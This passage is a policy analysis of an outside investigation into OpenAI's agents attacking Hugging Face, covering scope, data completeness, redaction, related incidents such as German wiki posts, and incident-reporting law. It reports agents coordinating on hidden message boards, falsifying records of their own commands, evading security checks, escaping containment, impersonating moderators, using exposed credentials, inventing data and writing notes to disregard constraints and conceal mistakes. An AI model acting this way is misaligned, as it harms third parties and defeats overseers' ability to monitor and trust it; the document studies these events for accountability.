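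The team also could not investigate whether the internal model would eventually have influenced public ones, for example by generating their training data. It could not assess whether the missing filters would have stopped the attack either, though it thought they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

Another excluded question was whether agents used the same message board to attack anybody besides Hugging Face. There seems to be no good reason for a team that already had the board's contents not to answer this, or at least report what it found. The Decoder mentions an update in which OpenAI said that credentials on four other platforms had been compromised, and the people who ran those platforms would presumably have wanted to know whether agents had used the board to attack them.

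The investigation's seven questions did not cover two important events from the 18 days it examined. On 27 June staff advised that the evaluation could continue, and on 7 July cyber evaluations resumed.

### Systems and data

OpenAI had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the main internal model after the attack, so even its own researchers could not use it. This was a sensible response to a model that had just attacked another company, but it ruled out experiments such as giving the model solvable tasks and checking whether it still looked for a message board. A developer could block ordinary use of such a model while letting investigators run it on an isolated machine. That would take some engineering, and perhaps more time than anyone had in August.

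The terms for transcripts were looser. The team could ask OpenAI for more, and its requests changed the report.

The team started its first visit with about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board. OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and, late on the last day, the full set of 1.2 million message-board entries. Many of these were fragments of files, and together the entries amounted to just over 70,000 messages and files. In its first draft, submitted on 1 August, the team warned that it could not draw confident conclusions because it did not know how complete the data was.

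Two days later the team sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data, which it described as optional. OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing data because reconstructing everything would take much longer. The team agreed, provided that it could describe the limitations clearly.

On its second visit, the team measured how complete the transcripts were. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. If the transcripts were complete, the team should have found every message's author in them. Of the 15 messages that concerned the attack on Hugging Face, it could find an author for three.

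With a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. It estimated that the team's transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity, which meant the investigators had been missing most of the attack.

This was partly because of how OpenAI had picked the transcripts. It had searched for signs of the intrusion itself, such as references to Hugging Face's internal systems. Such a search finds agents carrying out an attack but can easily miss those that organised or prepared it.

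For the third visit, OpenAI searched instead for agents that had interacted with the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. The team repeated its test on 100 messages and traced 93 to a specific action and six more to a likely author. It concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. With one miss in 100, the true share could also be just under 95%, but the data's coverage had clearly improved.

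The test works because the messages and the transcripts record the same events separately, so each can reveal gaps in the other. It can't find agents that took part in the attack without posting, but it means an investigator doesn't have to rely on a company's assurance that the data is complete.

With the fuller data, the team could see who had written and read each message, which let it put the agents' joint projects in order. It found that one agent had handed out around a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The team had previously mistaken part of that agent's name for the title of a project phase.

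The team also learned on the third visit that some agents had falsified the records of their own actions. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent appeared to run one command while something else happened. The cases the team found were small and obvious tests, but they are directly relevant to question 5, on concealment. A report based on the second visit would have answered that question without this evidence.

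More data may not be the only reason the team found falsified records. If such records were equally common in the earlier set of 285 transcripts, about 20 of those transcripts already contained some, and the team's first search for deception missed them. The team might also have found them on a third visit with more time but no new data.

### Interviews, time and tools

The team interviewed nine researchers, who explained how they understood the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had put the datasets together. They were the right people to answer the seven questions. Had the team also asked why the evaluation resumed on 7 July, it would have needed to interview whoever made that decision.

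The team published its report four weeks after the agreement but had access to the evidence on only six days. It wrote much of the report elsewhere, where it could not consult the evidence. After leaving the building, Wijk and colleagues added an anecdote about an agent under pressure from others to sacrifice its own task for an experiment, and they could not confirm whether the agent did so.

The team had AI agents read most of the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (word fragments). This depended on OpenAI raising the team's processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and ran 12 searches of the full dataset for particular kinds of behaviour. For three of these searches, including one on how agents evaded security checks, the team had no time to read much of the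 final output.

The agents doing this reading ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, one attacking agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and an analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

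The team found no sign that the model was lying to them but could not rule this out. Using a model that was not involved in the incident would reduce this risk. OpenAI might reasonably refuse to send its transcripts to a competitor, but it could let investigators run an openly available model on its own machines.

### Payment, redaction and publication

METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It estimates that the team's use was worth about $400,000. The team used the models to read OpenAI's transcripts, so this was not income, but few nonprofits could easily have paid for it themselves. A developer that supplies the computing power can limit an investigation by supplying less.

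OpenAI agreed at the outset that the team could describe the scope and terms in general, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, and the rest are paraphrased. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model.

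The limit on quotations probably did little harm, because the important claims rest on counts and the order of events. The missing context about training is a greater loss, since an investigator would need it to explain the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues mark such gaps and state on the first page that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

In addition to its role in redaction, OpenAI commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the team made changes in response. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admit that while drafting they were aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, a pressure that no redaction clause would remove. They write that this affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions.

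OpenAI received six drafts of the team's report between 1 and 21 August and used the team's findings in its own report. The team did not see OpenAI's report until it came out, and checking its claims was outside the scope of the investigation. This may be why the two reports, published on the same day, gave different reasons for the agents' attack on Hugging Face.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for the public to rely on an evaluator's private judgement. There are no settled methods yet, so outsiders need to see the evidence and argue about it. Cotra was one of the three investigators but wrote the article in a personal capacity.

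Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends a different arrangement, in which the company shows evaluators information that is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, and the evaluators publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. This works for a narrow factual question, such as whether agents gained access to a certain server, but less well for a question like motive, where careful readers can disagree about what the same transcript shows.

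### The case for a narrow scope

One good reason to keep an investigation small is speed. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one can give the public basic facts sooner. OpenAI was still working out what had happened when the team arrived, and the public had an outside account within a month of the agreement.

The team's three members also could not review all the results of their own searches in their six days of access. With the same team and access, adding five more questions would mostly have made the answers less thorough.

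Trade secrets are another reason, especially when an investigation covers training. A developer that let outsiders search its training data would be showing them some of its most valuable information. The arrangement was also voluntary, so OpenAI could have refused to let anyone in, and a developer that expects an open-ended inquiry may well refuse next time.

These arguments justify a small investigation but not the boundaries of this one. Looking for signs of tampering between 13 and 20 July would have revealed no more about OpenAI's methods than the transcripts the team already had. Finding out who approved the restart on 7 July would take a few interviews and some internal messages but no computing power, and might be quicker than answering any of the seven questions. Trade secrets do explain the exclusion of training, but that exclusion may have been the most damaging.

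### The case against

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, see the incident as an ordinary failure of safeguards, for which a company can be held responsible. They object to starting an inquiry by asking why the models misbehaved, because this makes the event look strange and unforeseeable, which could help the company defend itself.

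Their own timeline starts with management and runs for 64 days, from the first internal warning on 26 May to 29 July. After OpenAI confirmed its models' involvement on 20 July, it took until 23 July to shut down the research models and until 25 July to stop training and running them. On 29 July, the day it signed the agreement with METR and Redwood, it found one last copy still active.

This last period falls entirely outside the investigation's dates, and none of the seven questions would have covered it anyway. The criticism is right on this point, because anyone who read only the outside report would learn a lot about the agents but almost nothing about the people running them.

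However, Nguyen and colleagues go too far in treating behaviour as a distraction. The finding that agents falsified some of their own records matters to any inquiry into management, which would use the same records. The answer to question 7 also leads back to a staff decision to give agents a benchmark full of impossible tasks. Investigators have to study both behaviour and management, and they could start with either.

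Nguyen and colleagues also wrongly attach the figures of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages to the message board that staff noticed on 27 June. The outside team counted only the main board of July, because OpenAI's rebuild had wiped the earlier one. When investigators count only one part of a series of events, other people tend to apply the number to the rest.

Some critics think the investigation was not meaningfully independent, because OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data, could redact the text and would decide whether to invite the same people again. The last of these is a concern in any field where investigators depend on invitations, and the footnote about judgement calls suggests that it had some effect here.

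OpenAI did not control the conclusions. The report contradicts the company's account of the agents' motive and states how much data was missing from earlier drafts. The analysis can fairly be called independent, though the terms of the investigation were less so.

A sensible compromise would be to investigate in two stages. A small team would publish the basic facts within a month, and a second investigation would cover causes in training and decisions by staff. Agreeing on both stages at the start matters because a company has much less reason to accept the second once the first report is out and public attention has moved on.

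### METR's later terms at Anthropic

Anthropic also turned to METR after its own incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the fourth incident while assembling transcripts for METR. The prospect of outside review therefore improved the company's own search before any investigator had read the transcripts.

The most detailed terms available from METR's work at Anthropic are for risk assessments rather than incident investigations. The terms are still a useful comparison because they changed considerably within a few weeks.

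Under the earlier, more restrictive terms, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report when writing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and the company could veto publication altogether. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expected different terms in future.

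On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, workspace and use of internal tools, and that Anthropic could still require some redactions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November, after what METR calls a high-access assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator can evidently disagree with a developer in public even when the developer has a right to redact.

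| Term | Wijk and colleagues at OpenAI, August | Jurkovic and colleagues at Anthropic, October | METR at Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One incident | One section of a risk report | One section of a risk report |
| Evidence | Transcripts, messages and interviews | The internal report only | A private version of the report and extensive other data |
| Company's power over the text | Redacting non-public information | Vetoing publication or redacting any part | Redacting non-public information |
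| What the evaluators disclosed about redactions | Whether important information was missing | That there were none | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended on them |

The biggest advantage of giving incident investigators employee-like access would be that they could look for data themselves. At OpenAI, the team had to work out what was missing, ask for it and wait. It made a detailed proposal for broader data on 3 August, and the third visit took place twelve days later. Investigators who can search for themselves also don't have to rely on someone else's judgment of which transcripts are relevant. The drawback is that investigators who share an office with a company's staff for months may come to see things as the staff do.

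### Model clauses

The clauses below draw on what went wrong and right in the OpenAI case. A developer that invites investigators will probably not accept all of them. If it will accept only two, investigators should insist on testing the data for completeness and on publishing the result. Together, these seem to have widened the OpenAI investigation more than any other term did.

| Choice | Model clause |
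|---|---|
| Dates | The investigation covers events from the first known instance of the behaviour until the developer has secured copies of the relevant records. The investigators may move either date if they publish their reasons. |
| Systems | The investigation covers every model and server that played a part. The developer preserves each model and lets the investigators run it in isolation, even if nobody else may use it. |
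| Questions | The investigators answer the questions in the annex, which include who allowed the activity to start, continue or resume. If they find evidence on a matter outside the annex, they may report what they saw. |
| Data | The developer explains how it selected each dataset. The investigators may test whether the data is complete and publish the result. |
| Interviews | The investigators choose whom to interview, including managers and on-call staff, and may speak to staff without their managers present. |
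| Time | The investigators publish their first findings within 30 days and keep access to the evidence until they have published their final report. |
| Analysis tools | The developer provides enough computing power to analyse all the data. The investigators may use a model that had no part in the incident. |
| Payment | The investigators take no fee from the developer and disclose the value of any computing power or other support. |
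| Redaction | The developer may redact only trade secrets, personal data and details that would help an attacker. The report marks each redaction and states whether a conclusion depends on it. |
| Publication | The investigators may publish these terms in full. The developer has 14 days to propose redactions and may publish a reply, but it may not block or delay the report. |

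## Handling related incidents outside the investigation's scope

The investigation that METR and Redwood finished in August did not cover at least four related matters: the May message board, the use of leaked Hugging Face tokens on 26 May, the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure and the posts on the German wiki. Any investigation of a manageable size will leave some events out, so whoever sets the scope should decide at the same time what will happen to those events.

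Investigators have five options when a related incident falls outside their scope. They can widen the terms of reference, open a second investigation, refer the incident to another body, have the developer publish a separate account, or record the incident and the reasons for leaving it out.

### Choosing between the five options

Widening the terms to include a related incident is right when investigators need it to answer a question they have already agreed to, and can study it with the same people and the same kind of records. The May message board met both conditions. The METR and Redwood team had to explain how copies of the models collaborated, and OpenAI's researchers told the team that the models had been setting up boards since May. Widening the terms takes time, so it is easier in the first week than the last. Investigators should record the change and the reason for it in a dated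 amendment to the terms, and note any request the developer refused.

A second investigation makes more sense if the event raises a different kind of question or would delay the first report. The attack on OpenAI's infrastructure is a good candidate because it requires security specialists, and the first team had come to study the agents' reasoning. The first report should give the second investigation its own terms, a named lead and a start date, because a promise to look into something later is otherwise easy to forget.

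Investigators should refer some events to a body that has powers they lack. For example, OpenAI's leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users should go to a data protection authority, which can order a company to inform the people affected. The investigators should record what they passed on, to whom and when, and whether that body accepted the referral. If it declines, they have to decide again how to handle the event.

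The developer can also publish its own account, which is usually enough if the harm was small and outsiders can check the facts. OpenAI did this on 4 August for incidents in cyber evaluations run by other organisations. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, described two of them in a letter to OpenAI (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute had found agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol taking two unsanctioned actions that involved real external accounts and services. Irregular had found models reaching the internet after being told they had no access. Both testers had their own records and could have contradicted OpenAI. The developer's account should give the date of the event and the date the company learned of it, since a long gap between the two is often the most important fact.

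The last option is to record the event and why nobody will pursue it for now. The entry can be a single line that also states who decided this and what would reopen the matter. This takes little time, so investigators should do it for every related event they know about, even those they also hand to someone else. If a developer objects that a public list of excluded events is itself a disclosure, it could publish only the number of events.

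Reports about OpenAI's monitoring warranted at least such an entry. Reuters reported that some earlier tests had ended with monitoring systems disconnected. Casar (2026) complained on 2 September that OpenAI had not described, confirmed or denied these cases in any document.

| Event | What OpenAI did | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Message board of May | Described it in a talk and its technical report | Widen the terms |
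| Attack on OpenAI's infrastructure | Described it in its technical report | Second investigation |
| Leak of 53 ChatGPT images | Disclosed it without a date | Referral, and a public date |
| Incidents in outside evaluations | Published a separate account | The same |
| Reported disconnection of monitoring | Neither confirmed nor denied it by early September | Record it with reasons |
| Posts on the German wiki | Disclosed nothing publicly until others had | Record it in August, then publish a separate account |

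### What OpenAI knew about the wiki

The wiki posts show what happens when nobody chooses an option in time. As Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*, OpenAI's first public statement about the posts, on 5 September, did not explain what the company had known or when. The best evidence of this is still the OpenAI-linked traffic to the wiki that collusion.wiki reports from 21 June onwards, 30% of it on 26 June alone. Some staff had therefore probably seen the posts about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

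Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) gives a later date, reporting that OpenAI officials learned of the posts some weeks before September and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Both dates can be right if researchers knew in June and senior people heard only in August. In that case, OpenAI was slow to report the posts internally and then decided not to publish.

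The decision not to publish is the more serious charge, and the evidence for it comes from unnamed employees, who told Reuters that executives had pressed them to stay silent. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but this denial does not cover executives.

### The August reports and the reply to Congress

OpenAI had several good opportunities to mention the wiki before outsiders did. For example, its 26 August technical report covered the May and June events on the package server in some detail and could easily have included a paragraph on the wiki.

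METR, the outside team, was in a harder position because investigators can give reasons for excluding an event only if they know about it. It did list some of what it had left out, including "earlier incidents from training" and the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, but it took these from OpenAI's Black Hat talk. A developer should therefore have to give its investigators a list of every related event it knows of before the two agree on a scope.

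Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, goes further and writes in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026) that OpenAI excluded the wiki from the outside investigation. The agreed period did in effect exclude it, because it began four days after regular posting had stopped, but nothing public shows that this was the purpose. OpenAI had given a security reason for the start date. An earlier date alone would not have brought in the wiki anyway, because the seven questions concerned Hugging Face.

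The letter from Congress was a more direct test. On 10 August Casar and 28 other members had sent OpenAI 23 questions, with a deadline of 24 August. Three of these questions might have brought out the wiki:

- In question 4, the members asked how often the models involved, or others in the same family, had got onto the open internet without authorisation. OpenAI could have left the wiki out of its answer, because it had meant those agents to read the web.
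- In question 18, they asked about similar incidents affecting other companies, such as breaking into internal systems. A volunteer wiki hardly counts.
- In question 13, they asked how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised boundary, and whether this was during training, evaluation or internal use. Agents that wrote to websites they were only supposed to read had done exactly that.

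OpenAI replied on 31 August. In a footnote that Casar quotes, it acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" without describing or counting them. The wiki posts date mostly from those two months, but so does the first message board on the package server, which was already public. Readers could not have guessed from the footnote alone that a second group of agents had been writing to public websites. Casar noticed the gap and asked OpenAI again on 2 September, two days before the wiki became public, how many such cases there had been.

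Mowshowitz calls the reply a cover-up because question 13 rather clearly asked for this information. That word implies intent, but OpenAI may not have had a number it trusted, and it was still searching its logs weeks later. Anthropic may have had the same problem. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), the congressman's office complains that Anthropic failed to answer the same question.

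This would excuse an incomplete answer, but not leaving out a case OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI could have listed the known cases and added that it was still looking. The footnote was the worst choice, because it showed that OpenAI had thought about the earlier events and chosen not to describe them.

On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI, but it would not give the date. If the report arrived before 31 August, OpenAI had told the Commission something that it left out of its reply to Congress. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether this had happened. The record of a referral should therefore be public even if the referral's contents are confidential.

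### How outsiders found the posts

Stan (2026), in *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*, reports that Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd discovered the wiki activity while searching the open web in late August for signs of unauthorised agents. They had no tip-off and no access to OpenAI's systems. According to Mowshowitz, they found the message boards partly by asking GPT-5.6 Sol where it would look for one if it went rogue.

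Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding new sites within days, and by 9 September Fortune (2026) had reported 12 more. OpenAI could have searched its own records for all of these, while the volunteers had only the traces that agents left in public. Outside searches will miss anything on private systems or deleted pages, so they cannot replace a developer's own review, but they let the public test whether that review is catching what it should.

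### OpenAI's explanation, and the criticism

OpenAI defended its silence by saying that it had already disclosed similar misalignment and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that the wiki incident differed from the attack on Hugging Face, which had security consequences for a third party.

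The wiki also belonged to a third party. In June, its administrator was deleting the agents' pages while the agents made backups designed to last longer. Agents also impersonated the site's moderators. The damage was small compared with the break-in at Hugging Face, but the administrator was cleaning up after OpenAI's agents without knowing whose they were. OpenAI could have told the site's owner privately without first settling how the industry should report misalignment.

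Stan also questions whether OpenAI had disclosed anything comparable. She argues that the company publishes categories of risk but withholds specific instances. For example, it disclosed that Astra, its newest model at the time, sometimes tries to evade oversight. That disclosure is useful to researchers, but it does not tell website owners that agents are using their sites, and outsiders can't check a category against evidence as they can an event.

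Von Arx makes the strongest claim about the consequences in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, where she doubts that the attack on Hugging Face would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki activity. Disclosure would have had very little time to prevent the attack. If OpenAI had been required to publish within twelve business days of the first linked visit on 21 June, the deadline would have fallen on about 8 July, when the agents regained access to the internet. Counting from 26 June, it would have fallen in mid-July, after the attack was over. A public report could have prevented the attack only if it had come early and OpenAI had changed its evaluations within days. Telling OpenAI's own security responders in June would have been quicker and more likely to help.

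OpenAI's silence about one awkward event also brought it more scrutiny. In a letter released on 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted an OpenAI employee who told Time that internally "related incidents have been happening for a while" (Sen. Blumenthal's office, 2026). He asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment. Senator Josh Hawley opened his own investigation and, CyberScoop reports, accused the company of leaving important details out of its August report.

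### OpenAI's disclosure process of September 2026

OpenAI promised a disclosure framework on 5 September and published it, with its first six cases, on 16 September. It set targets of six and twelve business days for handling a case. *OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the cases.

Two related incidents involved notes that models had left for themselves during training. A version of Astra that OpenAI had not yet released wrote 27 times that it should disregard its normal constraints and not be subservient to humans. GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly wrote that it should conceal mistakes or misaligned behaviour.

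In two other cases, models made things up. One used exposed credentials without permission to look for a California county's earnings figures, didn't find them, and invented the data. The other worked out an answer itself but needed a web page to cite, so it uploaded a file and cited that. The last two cases involved communication. In one, agents used the package server as a message board. In the other, agents that were supposed to work only with local files shared them through public websites.

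By 16 October the total had reached 19.

The process answers Stan's criticism quite well because it discloses specific events. It also covers behaviour that security teams would not normally report, such as a model's notes to itself, and it does not require anyone to have been harmed. The wiki was the reason for the framework and would have qualified on both counts, but it is not among the first six cases as Forlini describes them. The case about the package server had already been public for six weeks.

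The biggest weakness is that the process is voluntary. OpenAI decides what counts as a case, and outsiders can't tell which events it considered and left out. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure has limits and that the law should require disclosure. Without such a law, OpenAI could still publish how many candidate cases it has reviewed and how many it has rejected, with reasons.

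The targets are also less strict than they look, because the deadline can start only once somebody has recognised a case. Even twelve business days is under three weeks, but many of the cases were months old when OpenAI published them. Such a deadline would not have helped with the May message board. To make the delay visible, each report should give three dates: when the event happened, when anyone at the company first saw it, and when the company classed it as a case.

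It is also unclear how often the models wrote such notes. Marcus Williams, a researcher at OpenAI, called the Astra model's 27 notes relatively infrequent, but nobody can judge this without knowing how many runs OpenAI searched. The company said only that Sol's notes had occurred "many" times.

Publishing cases one at a time also hides the links between them. Both the model that looked for the Californian figures and the agents that wrote to Hugging Face on 26 May had used exposed credentials. The agents that shared files through public websites behaved much like those on the wiki. If each report listed earlier cases with the same cause or behaviour, readers and OpenAI's own staff could see a pattern forming.

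Outsiders have continued to find cases that OpenAI had not published. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure on 25 September that its agents had accessed public information on two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, and data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no use of the commission's credentials and no access to non-public information there.

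The same day, Transluce, an independent research lab, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had attempted a crude, unsuccessful hack of a Department of Education website. Transluce also found activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at state websites in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York, though it could not clearly attribute all of this to OpenAI. A disclosure process limited to a company's own findings would not cover such reports. OpenAI said it was reviewing Transluce's findings, and it could reasonably apply its own deadlines to outside reports.

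### Texas City: reviewing other sites while the investigation continues

Other industries have more experience than AI developers in deciding what to do when an accident looks like part of a larger problem. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, began looking for the cause. Two other serious incidents followed at the refinery that summer.

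In August 2005, while still investigating the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the Chemical Safety Board urged BP to commission an independent panel on safety culture and oversight at all its US refineries. BP agreed, and James Baker, a former secretary of state, chaired the panel. It examined five refineries, including Texas City, but did not try to establish the cause of the explosion. Its report came out in January 2007, two months before the board's final report.

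The panel found serious deficiencies in process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases) at all five refineries. BP had relied too much on its low rate of personal injuries, which is a poor measure of explosion risk. An investigation confined to one unit at Texas City could not have shown that the other four sites had the same weaknesses.

A wider review should start as soon as there are signs that the same weakness exists elsewhere, without waiting for the first investigation to end. The two should address different questions so that they don't produce competing explanations of the accident.

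At OpenAI, the METR and Redwood team could have kept to its seven questions while a second group examined how the company supervised agents in training, evaluation and ordinary research. By the end of July, OpenAI knew that agents had gone out of bounds in more than one of these settings. Its early decisions also treated the absence of damage as a sign that a run could continue, which may be comparable to BP's reliance on its injury rate.

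BP set up and paid for the panel, so the comparison also supports those who doubt that company-funded reviews are independent. The panel's conclusions were nevertheless severe, partly because a public body had asked for the review and was still conducting its own investigation, which would have made a mild report look odd.

### Norfolk Southern: investigating the company as well as the accidents

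On 3 February 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. On 7 March the National Transportation Safety Board, the US transport investigator, opened a special investigation into the railway's organisation and safety culture. Since December 2021 the board had sent teams to five significant accidents involving the company. Three of those accidents had each killed an employee, the latest on the day the board announced the investigation.

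These accidents had no single obvious cause. Some were derailments, and others involved staff working on or near the tracks. The board kept investigating them separately so that investigators could address the technical details of each one, and used the special investigation to examine whether something about the company connected them.

This suggests that after several serious events at one company in a short time, investigators should examine the company, even if the events seem weakly linked or unrelated. They do not have to prove a shared cause first, because the purpose of the inquiry is to find out whether there is one. The wiki incident fits better in an investigation of OpenAI than in one of Hugging Face, because the clearest link between the two incidents is OpenAI's oversight.

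The trigger for reviewing a developer's management should depend on the severity or rate of incidents rather than a simple count, because larger operators have more accidents and OpenAI runs agents in enormous numbers. Calculating a rate requires the number of runs, which OpenAI has not published. A developer could agree in advance that, for example, three incidents affecting outside organisations within six months would lead to a review. Fixing the threshold beforehand would avoid arguments about whether the third incident was connected to the first.

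### Columbia: earlier events that did no harm

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The investigation board had a complete physical explanation and could have stopped there.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board went back through earlier shuttle flights. Foam had come off the tank on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which pictures were available. On six known flights before Columbia's last, most recently in October 2002, it had come off the same part of the tank as it did on that last flight. The original design requirements did not allow the tank to shed foam. But as shuttles kept returning safely, NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance matter. The board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to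 do with the accident as the foam did.

None of the six earlier foam losses had caused a disaster, so a scope limited to harmful events would have excluded them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board needed to examine them to explain why NASA had kept flying with a known defect, and why managers had not taken the foam strike on Columbia more seriously while the crew was still in orbit. So when earlier events involve the same mechanism as the accident, they belong in the main investigation, even if they caused no harm. Investigators should find out how the organisation classified each event at the time and who accepted the risk.

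The message boards of May and late June were OpenAI's nearest equivalent to NASA's earlier foam losses. Staff had noticed both boards but treated them as a research question, whereas NASA had treated the foam losses as a maintenance matter. To cover these events, the METR and Redwood investigation would have needed an earlier start date, more transcripts, and interviews with the staff who saw the first warnings. The team would also have had to reconstruct the wiped May messages from the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them.

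## Which incidents the law requires developers to report

Investigators can include a harmless early event in their inquiry only if somebody tells them about it. Mandatory reporting, a legal duty to tell an authority about certain incidents within a set time, is one way to make that happen. How many incidents it covers depends mostly on the reporting trigger, the condition that makes an incident reportable. The US state laws on frontier AI mostly use triggers based on death, injury or enormous losses, and OpenAI's agents caused none of these.

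### The rules in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, in an amended version that the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The EU AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets out how providers of the most capable models can meet those duties.

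The table's California entries come from the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and its New York entries come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| Rules | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Internal and unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Death or injury from loss of control, or from tampering with or theft of a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation | Covered |
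| RAISE Act, New York, from 1 January 2027 | The same | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident has occurred; 24 hours as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, as in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Covered if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York |
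| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Disputed, because the Act excludes research and testing before a model is on the market |
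| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | As in the Act, with a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | As in the Act | None of its own | Covers a model's whole life, including development |

The Code also asks for an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

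*Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that Illinois adopted a law in July that mirrors those of California and New York.

### California's four triggers

SB 53 calls a reportable event a "critical safety incident" and defines four kinds. Two of them require a death or bodily injury: loss of control of a model, and unauthorised access to its weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model behaves.

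The third kind is harm from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have evaded the control of its developer or user, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or helped somebody make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

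The fourth kind of incident, which requires no harm, is a model using deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The deception counts only if it occurs "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This is the only one of the four kinds that might cover the events of July 2026.

The law covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whether or not the developer has released it. A report must state whether the incident involved internal use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Only these larger developers face the civil penalty, so a small company that trained a frontier model would have to report incidents but could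 not be fined for failing to do so.

Reports go through a confidential channel described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and they are exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce an anonymized annual summary. Members of the public can also report incidents, so the researchers who found the German wiki posts could have sent them to the state. However, the office has to review only developers' reports.

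### When the clock starts in New York

New York copied California's four triggers almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* claims that the law's main advantages over California's include a shorter deadline of 72 hours and a duty to report on reasonable belief.

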